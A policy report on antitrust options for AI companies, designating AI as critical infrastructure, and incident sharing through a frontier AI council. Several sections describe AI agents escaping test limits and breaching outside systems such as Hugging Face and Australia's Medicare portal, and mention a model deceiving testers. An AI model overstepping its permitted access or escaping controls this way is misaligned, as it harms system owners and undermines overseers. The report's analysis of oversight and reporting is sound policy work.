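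Informal government approval would not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune just because officials had known of their scheme and tolerated it. The president's signature on the White House Accord therefore does not exempt its six corporate signatories. Still, the deadlines that CNA reports carry little antitrust risk, because they concern only each company's own controls.

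### Four routes to legal protection

**A Justice Department review letter** is the simplest route. Companies describe a plan in detail before they start, and the department tells them whether it currently intends to challenge it. In October 2014 it told CyberPoint, a security company, that it did not intend to challenge a platform for exchanging information on cyberattacks. This platform is a close precedent for the Forum's agreement. Earlier that year, the department and the FTC had jointly advised that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law.

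A letter reassures companies but gives them no immunity. The department can change its mind, and the FTC, a state or a private company can still sue. The department would probably not issue a favorable letter for a pact on release dates. Meserole asked Congress in June for clear guidance on what antitrust law allows companies to share. In December 2024, the two federal agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left lawyers with less guidance.

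**Registration under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act** reduces the cost of losing a lawsuit. The act covers joint research, including testing and the exchange of research information. To register, the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, and the government publishes a notice with their names and aims. Courts must then judge the venture under the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs recover only their actual losses instead of triple that amount. If a smaller developer proved that it had lost $200 million because of the venture, the partners would owe $200 million instead of $600 million.

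The act does not cover some agreements that AI companies might want. Its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict the partners' other research unless the restriction is needed to protect shared secrets, so a promise to slow down training falls outside it. In 2004 Congress extended the act to organisations that develop standards, but only if they are open, balance the interests involved, and provide due process and appeals. An authority controlled by three companies might not qualify. Even if it did, the extension would protect the authority but not the companies that take part in it.

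**A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act** offers much stronger protection. Section 708 lets the government invite companies to cooperate when officials find a possible direct threat to national defence, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. The Attorney General must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government then supervises the meetings, and companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in August 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate deliveries during the COVID-19 pandemic.

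This is the only existing route of the four that could plausibly cover an agreement on pace. It would also exempt the work from FACA's open-meetings rules. But the companies cannot start the process themselves. Trump called existential fears about AI "a hoax" in mid-September. He set up a task force on AI three weeks later, but his administration has shown no public interest in organising a slowdown. An agreement under section 708 also lasts at most five years unless the government renews it.

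**The Banks–Schiff bill**, from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would create a new antitrust exemption for AI companies that share information about certain dangers. NDTV Profit lists these as loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Loss of control and data extraction go well beyond the 2015 information-sharing act, whose antitrust exemption covers only cyber threats and defences.

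The reference to Chinese companies probably includes distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on large numbers of answers from a better model. Several US companies may see the same customer doing this under different names, and comparing records would expose the pattern. Meserole said clearer guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. The bill, as NDTV Profit describes it, would protect the comparison of records. It may not protect an agreement to cut off the customer, because a joint refusal to deal is a boycott.

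By mid-September the proposal had become part of an annual defence bill, according to an unnamed person who spoke to reporters. That improves its chances, since Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year. But the same report rated the odds of any AI measure passing in 2026 as slim, and Congress does not appear to have enacted this one by early December. If passed as reported, the proposal would protect the kind of sharing that already carries the least legal risk, but not an agreement to delay.

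### Do the companies need a waiver?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a limited antitrust waiver as part of the plan in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. The first part of the plan gives outside evaluators permanent access to a company's systems. Anthropic adopted that part on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company needed a waiver for this, because section 1 applies only to agreements and a company may copy a rival's public decision.

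Amodei is right that the industry would need legal cover to go further and coordinate the pace of development. A waiver from an agency would not be enough, because it could not stop private plaintiffs from suing. The companies would need an act of Congress or an agreement under the Defense Production Act. Public statements also carry some risk. If one chief executive offered to pause on condition that named rivals did the same, the FTC could treat the offer as an invitation to collude.

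Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's global policy work, said in September that the three companies did not need a waiver to coordinate on safety. That is largely correct for threat information, testing methods and fair voluntary standards. He cited airlines as a precedent, and they do share safety data. But slowing AI development is closer to having airlines cut flights at crowded airports, and for that a 2003 law has the Transportation Secretary call the airlines to a meeting with the aviation regulator. Lehane's example supports cooperation on safety methods much better than it supports a private agreement on the pace of development.

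FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He thinks the leading companies are asking for "barriers to entry" that would protect them from challengers. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, went further and accused the dominant US companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez competes with those companies, so he has an interest in the rules, but he accepts that AI needs guardrails and objects mainly to who would write them.

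Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable for a certification scheme, as the conduit case shows, and there is wider evidence that large firms bend rules in their own favour. It is less convincing as an objection to the Banks–Schiff bill, because telling a rival about a jailbreak does not keep a newcomer out of the market. A newcomer that never received the warnings could still be at a disadvantage, so Congress could address much of his concern by making the exemption depend on fair access for smaller developers. The companies have a practical reason to answer Ferguson, because a Justice Department letter would not bind his agency.

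Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should make sure its own products are safe. His approach carries the least antitrust risk, but it gives a company little protection against a rival that releases first and tests later, which is the problem Amodei wants to solve. Meta itself, however, joined the Forum's information-sharing agreement and later signed the White House Accord, which promises joint standards.

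Meta's position also matters for any pact among the other developers. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to slow down while Meta and xAI carried on, customers could still turn to Meta or xAI, so the three could more easily defend the pact under the rule of reason. But that competition would also make the slowdown less effective. A pact that included every leading developer would slow the technology more, but it would be much harder to defend without a statute.

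## Should AI become a critical infrastructure sector with its own council?

The government could give frontier AI developers a council in two ways. The president could make AI the 17th critical infrastructure sector, and its companies could then form a council as the water utilities did. Or CISA could create a council under ANCHOR-CI without adding a sector. *The Invisible Backbone*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2026, argues for the new sector, although much of its evidence would support either choice.

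### How an industry becomes a sector

A 2001 law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets that the country relies on so heavily that losing them would be "debilitating" for its security, its economy, or people's health or safety. Presidents have listed the sectors in directives. In the defence authorisation act for 2021, Congress added a procedure for revising the list, which is now in the U.S. Code's *Sector Risk Management Agencies*:

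1. At least once every five years, the Secretary of Homeland Security reviews the list with CISA's director and the lead agencies, and recommends any changes.
2. The president has 180 days to consider the recommendations, revise the list "as appropriate", and explain to Congress why he accepted or rejected them.
3. The government publishes any new designation in the Federal Register.

The president can also create a subsector within an existing sector. The law doesn't require him to wait for a recommendation, so he could probably add AI by directive at any time.

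The first review ran late. The Department of Homeland Security (2021) dated its report 12 November, more than four months after the deadline. It proposed evaluating two possible new sectors, space and the bioeconomy (industries that use biotechnology to make products such as drugs and fuels). President Biden took a year to reply, about twice as long as the law allowed, in the White House's *Letter from the President to Select Congressional Leadership* (2022). NSM-22 followed in April 2024 and added neither sector, as Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo* (2024) reported. If the five years run from the 2021 report, the next review was due in November 2026, but no result appears to be public.

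CISA's tests for a new sector come from the same 2021 report. It lists five questions, which Americans for Responsible Innovation condenses to four:

- **A coherent set of assets.** Do the assets belong together and provide a common function to the economy, government or society?
- **Debilitating effects if disrupted.** Could a disruption seriously harm security, the economy, public health or safety?
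- **Inadequate existing frameworks.** Does the industry face risks that current rules and bodies do not fully address?
- **A benefit from coordination.** Do the companies and agencies need a lasting partnership beyond the ones they have?

CISA should recommend an industry as a new sector only if the answer to every question is yes. The answers require judgement, and the Department of Homeland Security expected that a review might produce several options instead of a yes or no. It also warned against creating too many sectors. The United States already had far more than the average country in a 2018 international survey, and having many sectors can divide work that agencies should do together.

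### The proposal for an AI sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation would include the organisations, facilities and technologies whose primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems. It divides them into four components:

- **Models and software**, including model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.
- **Computing infrastructure**, mainly data centres and the hardware that runs AI.
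- **Hardware design and manufacturing**, from chip designers to chip factories.
- **Delivery systems**, the platforms through which customers use the models.

After designating the sector, the president would name a lead agency. That agency would work with companies on security standards, identify the firms whose failure would do the most damage, and bring AI companies together with the sectors they depend on, such as energy. Intelligence agencies would assess the threats to AI and share their findings with companies where the law allows. The federal rule on reporting cyber incidents would also apply to AI companies.

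The published report calls for an "AI-specific" lead agency but does not name one. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote it, chose CISA in an interview for CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. She cited its legal mission, its experience leading eight other sectors, and its authority to coordinate across departments.

### How well AI meets the four tests

The four components fit together as a supply chain. Chips go into data centres, data centres train and run models, and platforms deliver the models to customers. The sector's boundary is less clear, because a large cloud provider's data centre may run AI models beside ordinary websites and payroll systems, so it has no obvious primary purpose. The proposal also covers outside infrastructure built specifically for AI, such as the cables between AI data centres, although communications is already a sector.

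Some overlap is harmless, since companies have sat on two councils before. But a chip maker worried about gallium supplies and a developer worried about stolen weights would have fairly little to discuss. A narrower sector of frontier developers and the data centres that run their models would pass the coherence test more easily.

The report's evidence on disruption mostly measures how much people use AI rather than how much they depend on it. It cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees said they used AI several times a week, but the survey does not show what would happen if they lost their AI tools for a day. Other examples have little to do with frontier models. Banks have used AI to detect fraud for more than a decade, and that work would probably continue if OpenAI's services went down.

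The evidence about shared weaknesses is stronger. Many products depend on a few models, so a hidden fault in one model could spread widely. In July 2025 an attacker put malicious instructions into an Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error stopped them from running. Americans for Responsible Innovation also cites Iran's attack on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, which shows that a hostile state will target such buildings.

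However, the 2001 definition concerns the loss of a service, and some of the most serious threats to AI do not interrupt service. A spy who copies a model's weights leaves the original running, so theft matters for national security but is not evidence that AI is infrastructure. AI probably still meets the definition, because CISA asks only whether a disruption *could* be debilitating. A study of what hospitals and utilities did during past outages of the main models would make the case much stronger.

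The test of existing frameworks is easy to pass, because few industries have rules that "fully" address their risks. AI passes because no agency has overall responsibility for protecting the industry. The report is less persuasive about why AI should become a sector when officials rejected space and the bioeconomy. It says they rejected the bioeconomy because its risks were not distinctive enough, and it answers convincingly that AI has unusual risks, such as poisoned training data. But officials rejected space because it was already part of "many different sectors". The report answers that space at least has regulators, but much of its own evidence shows AI spreading through government, finance, energy and software, so the officials' reasoning about space would keep AI in the existing sectors too.

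The gap has also narrowed since August. Blaze Media's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026) quotes a government statement of 2 December that the administration is bringing together AI developers, cloud providers, chip designers and manufacturers, and infrastructure operators. This group is close to the membership of the proposed sector, and the administration is convening it without a sector designation. Such meetings may stop when officials lose interest, so they do not fully replace a lead agency with legal duties.

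Americans for Responsible Innovation largely assumes that coordination would help. It shows that companies share weaknesses no single company can fix, then presents designation as the remedy without showing that sector partnerships reduce such weaknesses. Humphreys describes mixed assessments of the existing partnerships, some of which attracted little interest while others helped build active communities. The Department of Homeland Security conceded in 2021 that it had no uniform method for assessing the partnerships.

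*US trade groups call for AI cyber risk coordination* (Salivio, 2026) reports that in May 2026, trade associations from industries including finance, health care and chemicals asked for more structured collaboration between government, infrastructure sectors and frontier AI developers. But the associations wanted the government to update its existing channels. Their letter therefore supports the need for a partnership, but does not show that it has to be a new sector.

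### Two former officials' doubts

Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, and Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's National Risk Management Center, both told CyberScoop that they expect frontier AI to count as critical infrastructure one day. They have doubts about how the government would make that happen and how well the sector would work.

Hayden, now at a federal technology contractor, predicts that departments will fight over which of them leads. He recalls that attempts to create a space sector were "as complicated as trying to find an owner", because every department had to agree on the lead agency before the documents could move forward. The Treasury and the Commerce Department already have prominent roles in AI policy and might not want to give them up.

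Such a dispute is hard to settle within the government. The body that coordinates the agencies responsible for infrastructure works by consensus, according to CISA's *Federal Senior Leadership Council Charter* (2024). A single department could therefore hold up an agreement until the White House stepped in.

If several agencies qualified to lead a sector, the Department of Homeland Security would choose between them based on their technical expertise, the industry's trust in them, and their resources. No agency is clearly ahead on all three for AI. CAISI has tested unreleased models but has a small budget and no permanent director. CISA knows how to run a sector but has less experience with frontier models. A bill that House Democrats reintroduced in October would give CISA an AI task force to coordinate the agency's offices and look for gaps in its workforce, according to MeriTalk's *House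 Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force*.

Commerce and CISA could lead the sector together. Some sectors already have two lead agencies, though the 2021 report found that neither the law nor the presidential directive explained how they should divide the work. Joint leadership would combine CAISI's knowledge of models with CISA's contacts among infrastructure operators. It would also avoid having to choose one leader, but the agencies could then argue indefinitely over who does what.

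Kolasky, now at a supply chain risk company, warns against telling AI to "function like the other 16 sectors" when those sectors are "all over the place". Such an order wouldn't specify whether AI should copy a sector that works well or one that barely works. The Department of Homeland Security thought differences in laws and regulations probably explained much of why some sectors did better than others. If so, an AI council with no regulator behind it would start at a disadvantage. CISA has also been slow to fix the uneven performance across sectors. GAO found in 2023 that CISA had set no milestones or timelines for finishing its work to help lead agencies carry out their duties.

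### Four routes to a council

| Route | Legal step | Speed | Lead agency | Likely members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI sector | President adds AI to the list, with a notice in the Federal Register | Weeks if the president insists, years if he follows the last review | President's choice, probably CISA or Commerce | Developers, cloud and data centre companies, chip makers |
| Place in the information technology sector | CISA's director adds companies to the existing council; a formal subsector needs a designation | Weeks for new members, longer for a subsector | CISA | Developers beside software, hardware and network companies |
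| ANCHOR-CI industry council | CISA's director approves the council and its members | Weeks, once CISA has working rules | CISA runs it; no sector lead agency needed | Developers, cloud and data centre companies, perhaps chip makers |
| ANCHOR-CI cross-sector council | CISA's director approves the council and its members | Weeks, once CISA has working rules | CISA runs it, with other lead agencies taking part | Developers with utilities, banks, hospitals and agencies |

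The speeds are estimates, except that the last review took almost two and a half years from the department's report to NSM-22.

If AI became its own sector, the law would require a lead agency to assess the sector's risks, serve as its everyday contact in government and help manage incidents. The other routes would not create these duties. The duties would continue even if ANCHOR-CI ended, as it will in mid-2028 unless the Secretary of Homeland Security renews it. Designation alone would not create a working council. The Secretary made election systems a subsector in January 2017, under the older rules, and the suppliers' council took about a year more to form. An AI sector's council would also need CISA's approval under ANCHOR-CI.

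Covering frontier models under the existing information technology sector would take the least effort, and Hayden sees it as one option. But a handful of AI developers would then be joining a large council concerned with cybersecurity in general. A developer might hesitate to describe an attempted theft of its model weights to dozens of software companies, some of which build competing products.

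An industry council would keep the group small. According to HSToday, cloud providers, data centre operators and advanced technology companies have long had no natural place in the sector system. AFCEA, an association for defence and technology professionals, reports that membership can extend to emerging industries. But infrastructure operators, who would suffer many of the consequences of an AI failure, might have no regular seat.

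A former CISA official writing in CyberScoop names AI threats as a possible subject for a cross-sector council. Such a council would be the best place to discuss how a hospital should respond when AI models start finding flaws in its equipment faster than the manufacturer can repair them. It would be less suitable for developers to discuss secrets about their own models. FDD warns that extra councils could duplicate meetings that infrastructure companies already attend, which would particularly burden companies with few staff.

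An industry council is the most sensible of the four options to try first. CISA could set it up without settling which department owns AI policy, and could hold joint sessions with operators when a threat concerned them. If the council failed, CISA could close it without dismantling a sector. The president could still designate AI as a sector later, and evidence from a working council could help show whether AI meets the test on the benefits of coordination.

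### A security council may have no mandate over safety

None of these routes automatically lets a council address dangers posed by AI itself. Suppose a developer discovers that its new model is far better than any earlier model at helping people make a pathogen. Nobody has attacked the model, it still works, and no infrastructure has failed. A company that did not want to discuss the finding could argue that it was outside the council's purpose.

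The law gives that argument some support. The 2001 definition concerns the harm from losing infrastructure and does not cover harm that infrastructure might do while running normally. When lead agencies share threat information, the law directs them to physical security and cybersecurity. Rural Health Information Hub summarises ANCHOR-CI's aim as "a secure and resilient critical infrastructure and cyberspace". Americans for Responsible Innovation says developers need both safety and security, but it uses "safety" to mean building robust systems, and almost all the threats it analyses come from attackers.

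Despite these limits, a council could discuss a model that shut down a utility's pumps by mistake, because lead agencies must work on "all hazards", which include accidents. It could also discuss a model that broke into a hospital's computers on its own, because the hospital would have suffered a cyber intrusion. But members might study how the model got in without asking why it tried. The Anthropic model's visa forms would be harder to fit in. The State Department said nobody had compromised its systems, so a council for cyber incidents could have ignored the case.

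This division of labour causes less trouble in the nuclear sector, which is one of the 16, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission separately regulates reactor safety. AI has no equivalent regulator, so a subject that its council declined to discuss might have no other permanent forum.

A charter that covered safety from AI would need at least four additions to the usual text:

- **A wider purpose.** The council would cover serious harm that models cause or make possible, even when there is no attacker and the model is working as its developer intended.
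- **Earlier discussion.** Members could raise dangerous behaviour that they found in testing, before it had harmed anyone or disrupted any infrastructure.
- **Different people.** Developers would send safety researchers as well as security chiefs, who may know exactly who logged in to a system but not why a model deceived its testers. CAISI would need a government seat, as would health agencies for work on pathogens.
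- **More recipients for its advice.** Advice on testing models would need to reach the Commerce Department as well as the Secretary of Homeland Security, and advice on biological risks would need to reach the health agencies.

Because the council would operate within ANCHOR-CI, its own charter may not be enough to let it cover a subject with no link to infrastructure or cyberspace. The Secretary would probably have to widen the purpose of the whole framework, which should be possible by notice.

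CISA could instead limit the council to security and leave safety to CAISI or a future regulator. A narrow council would be easier to start, but its charter should state the limit plainly so that officials do not assume a council for protecting data centres also addresses dangerous models.

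## What would a frontier AI council need to share?

Even if a council's charter covers safety from AI, its members must still decide what to tell one another and how widely each report may be shared. A test result that alerts a health agency to a new danger could also give a criminal an idea for causing harm.

### What to share, and with whom

| Information | Who needs it | Harm that disclosure could do | How widely it should go |
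|---|---|---|---|
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | CAISI, the NSA, health agencies, other developers | Reveals an unreleased product; detailed answers could teach an attacker | Full results to government evaluators, the type of danger to other developers, a summary to the public at release |
| Safety incidents and near misses | Owners of affected systems, government, other developers | Lawsuits and embarrassment; the method could be copied | Owner and government at once, lessons to all developers, a public account once the owner's system is secure |
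| Attempted theft of model weights | FBI, intelligence agencies, CISA, other developers, cloud providers | Shows the thief what investigators know | Details to a small group with clearances, technical traces to all developers and cloud providers |
| Misuse by customers | Other developers, likely victims, police in serious cases | Exposes customers' private data; warns the offender | Methods to developers, warnings without names to the sectors at risk |
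| Failures of safeguards | Developers of similar models, CAISI | Gives readers a working way around the safeguard | Safety staff only, until developers have repaired it |
| Plans for emergencies | Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators, agencies | Shows an attacker where the response is weak | Contacts and roles to everyone who would respond, an outline to the public |

Most of these reports need different versions for different readers. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can help a beginner correct a failed step in growing a virus. Government evaluators need the test questions, the answers and access to the model. Another developer only needs to know what kind of question to test its own models with. Companies that sell synthetic DNA may need to screen some orders more closely, and they can do that without knowing which model prompted the warning. The public can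 learn that the model crossed a danger threshold, and what the developer did about it, without seeing the biological details.

In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's agreement covered some of these exchanges between developers, but none with governments or the owners of systems that a model had entered.

Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are the hardest category to define. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Other developers could learn from that attempt, but if members reported every blocked request, a council would receive more reports than it could handle. A workable rule might require members to report every case in which a model gets past a control, but to report failed attempts only when a model persists or several models do the same thing.

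Members also have to find these events before they can report them. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of old records, using around 7,000 specialised processors. A small developer could not afford that, so a council could infer little about how its models behave from a lack of reports.

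### CISA's playbook for AI security incidents

CISA wrote a procedure for some of these reports well before the 2026 incidents. It ran two tabletop exercises, in which companies, federal agencies and foreign partners talked through an imaginary AI security incident, and used the lessons to write its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025). The playbook is mainly for partners in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the agency's channel for working with companies on current threats, but anyone may send a report. Reporting is voluntary, and CISA accepts incomplete information.

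Its checklist asks for:

- what happened, how the company detected it, and how confident the company is
- the model's name, version, developer and stage of development
- the outside systems that the model could reach
- the victims, the information lost and the severity of the harm
- the attacker's identity and methods, if known
- any prompt that defeated the model's safeguards, with the model's response
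- the repairs under way.

CISA combines the reports, checks them, removes identifying details and adds information from other sources. It can then notify victims, help companies detect the same attack or coordinate action against the attacker's infrastructure. It can also share the information with other agencies and foreign governments if the report's Traffic Light Protocol label allows. The 2015 information-sharing act would protect only part of such a report.

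The playbook explicitly excludes AI safety, which it describes as "risks to human life, health, property, or the environment", and tells companies to handle those risks under their own procedures. The developer with the virus finding would therefore have no reason to use the form.

An agent entering someone else's computer is a cyber incident, so a developer could have reported the 2026 cases this way. The checklist assumes a human attacker, though. It has entries for that person's tools and attempts to cover their tracks, but none for why a model ignored its limits or whether the developer's other models might do the same. A council could add those questions fairly easily, and the existing questions about the model and its access would still be useful.

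### The 2026 incidents, date by date

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their agents had entered outside systems during training or testing. The table lists the main cases, with a dash where the date is unclear.

| Incident | When it happened | Developer knew | Affected party told | Government told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | 16 July, without OpenAI's name; 21 July, with it |
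| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Cyber agency on 15 September, prime minister's office about four days later | 24 September |
| Three other Australian agencies (OpenAI) | June | Mid-August | September | September | 24 September |
| New South Wales government (OpenAI) | About late September | – | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours | By 6 October |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | – | – | 30 July |
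| US visa forms (Anthropic) | May to August | – | Before October | Before October | October |
| Outside systems (Meta) | – | By late August | – | – | By late August |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The best record of the breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. It uses Australian time, so some accounts date the breach to 18 June. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates Anthropic's earliest case to April. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports Meta's disclosure.

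In the Medicare case, 97 days passed between the breach and the public announcement. OpenAI took 54 days to discover what its agent had done, then waited another 29 before telling Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The Australian government took another 14 days to tell the public.

A council could probably have shortened the 29 days most. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. But its notice was still incomplete. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, the passwords or keys that open a system. Yet IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) lists credentials among the material that OpenAI later said the model retrieved. The two statements may refer to different things, but a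 short early notice, followed by corrections, would have helped Services Australia more.

KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon also said OpenAI had been trying to invent a standard for its own voluntary actions and "should have been probably talking to more people" about it. A council is a natural place for that conversation before an incident. OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties even when it does not fully understand what happened, and the New South Wales case suggests it can do so quickly.

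Some of the delay after 10 September was also avoidable. OpenAI wrote to a public tip mailbox, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia saw the email. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the country's cyber agency the same day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email. A list of duty officers reachable at any hour would have removed much of that delay. A US council would not have Australian agencies as members, but CISA could have called its Australian counterpart.

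Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports the gap between the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's notice, but OpenAI was unaware of the attack for most of that time. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and had already reported the intrusion to the police. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. If a council had existed, Hugging Face or CISA could have asked the few companies with agents that capable to check their logs, which might have identified OpenAI as the source up to three days sooner.

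Earlier warnings never got far inside OpenAI. In late May, a team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to one of the evaluations, but the on-call team advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI told the maker of the affected software about a flaw on 6 July and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The company therefore had a routine for reporting a software flaw but apparently none for reporting that its agents kept escaping their limits. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* draws attention to the same weeks.

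A council could have spread the May warning, though it cannot fix a company's internal communications. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack prompted a review of older activity. After the same attack, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for cases like the Australian ones and found none. News of one incident evidently made companies look for others. If OpenAI had told its rivals in late May that agents were getting out of test environments, the searches might have begun before the Medicare breach on 19 June. But someone at OpenAI would first have had to recognise that the warning was worth sharing, and its leaders did not.

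After the attack, other developers also had to wait for technical details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes their public appeals in the week of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI (2026) gave preliminary findings in that announcement and added some facts about other affected services a week later, but the full technical report did not come out until 26 August. Through a council, OpenAI could have briefed rivals' security staff in confidence while it checked the remaining details.

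### Compulsory reporting in California, New York and the EU

As of December 2026, some developers are legally required to report AI incidents. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply.

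| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main triggers | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this raises catastrophic risk | Largely the same as California's | Serious harm to people, property, the environment or fundamental rights; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights |
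| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cyber breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

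The deadlines are all shorter than OpenAI's 29 days. Counting from 12 August, a report on the Medicare breach would have been due on 15 August under New York's deadline, 17 August under the EU's five-day limit and 27 August under California's.

The reporting triggers are a bigger problem. The Medicare breach injured nobody, and California limits "catastrophic risk" to dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The deception trigger would require evidence that the model had tricked OpenAI itself. SB 53 therefore probably did not require a report, and New York's similar definition would not have changed that. The EU's category of serious cyber breaches fits better, but the AI Act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, and OpenAI was running an internal model it did not plan to release. The Next Web also questions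 whether the Act covers the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

All three systems also send the report to a government office, which may be on a different continent from the victim. The planned federal rule on cyber incidents would instead require the organisation under attack to report, so no report would be made if the victim had not noticed the attack. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not written.

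A better trigger would be a developer learning that its model has entered a system without permission. The developer would then notify the system's owner and the cyber agency in the owner's country within 72 hours, even if it had not yet established the harm, and send corrections later. By early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, so a large company could manage the number of notices this rule would produce.

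### Proposals for combining duties with a council

Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the government will use lessons from the Medicare portal breach to draft its planned AI standards legislation. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome a duty to report because such a rule would set "clear expectations". The argument is sound, even though a company under investigation has reason to appear cooperative, because without a common rule, a company that discloses quickly gets bad publicity while slower rivals look safer.

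In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommend combining compulsory, voluntary and public reporting. Compulsory reports would cover serious incidents, and the other two would pick up problems the rules missed. The 2026 cases support that division. An intrusion has a victim who needs to know, so disclosure should not depend on the developer's goodwill. A strange test result may have no victim and be hard to define in law, and a company is more likely to mention it in a confidential meeting.

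Mengesha's proposal for a standing venue and a registry of response plans would help with another part of the problem, because OpenAI's staff would know in advance whom to call in Canberra, though the proposal would not make them call. Strengthening existing channels, as Meserole prefers, suits exchanges between developers, but it would have done little for Services Australia, which had never heard of the incident and was not part of any such channel.

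The simplest arrangement would legally require urgent notices and use the council for near misses, safeguards and emergency plans. Developers should still be able to bring an incident to the council after reporting it, so that rivals can learn from it. Reports should not go only to the council, because its closed meetings would keep the information from victims and the public.

### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

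US aviation already combines mandatory reporting with voluntary cooperation. Airlines must report accidents immediately to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them. They also work with the government in a voluntary group, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), founded CAST in 1997 to reduce the risk of fatal accidents. CAST is probably the best-documented case of a joint council that shares safety information, sets a numerical goal and reports the result.

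CAST originally studied past crashes, identified their causes and chose measures that airlines could adopt voluntarily. As crashes became rarer, its members needed data on flights that had almost gone wrong. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, helped launch a system for sharing this data, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), and analyses the data. Seven airlines signed up in 2007, and more than 220 operators of all kinds now take part, according to ASIAS. NHTSA (2016), the federal road safety agency, noted that by 2016 airlines flying 99% of US commercial operations were voluntarily contributing data.

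The system works roughly as follows:

1. Airlines contribute recordings from their aircraft and safety reports from their crews.
2. Analysts combine the data without identifying the airline or crew, and look for patterns that no single airline could see.
3. CAST studies the cause and recommends a measure.
4. Airlines decide whether to adopt it, and FAA inspectors check that they have dealt with the risk.
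5. Analysts use later data to see whether the measure worked.

At Denver's airport, for example, aircraft approaching two parallel runways were setting off cockpit collision alarms. The response was a new approach to one runway, angled three degrees away from the other. An airline that saw only its own alarms could easily have blamed its pilots.

Participants need to be confident that nobody will use the data they share against them. A 1996 law lets the FAA withhold voluntarily supplied safety information from the public, and the airlines' agreements limit its use. Even so, Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit that promotes air safety, found that smaller operators of business aircraft feared misuse and doubted they would gain much from joining.

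CAST aimed to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% in ten years, and the reported fall was 83%. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* and MITRE, which has worked with the programme from early on, attribute the fall to CAST's measures. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* more cautiously credits them along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities.

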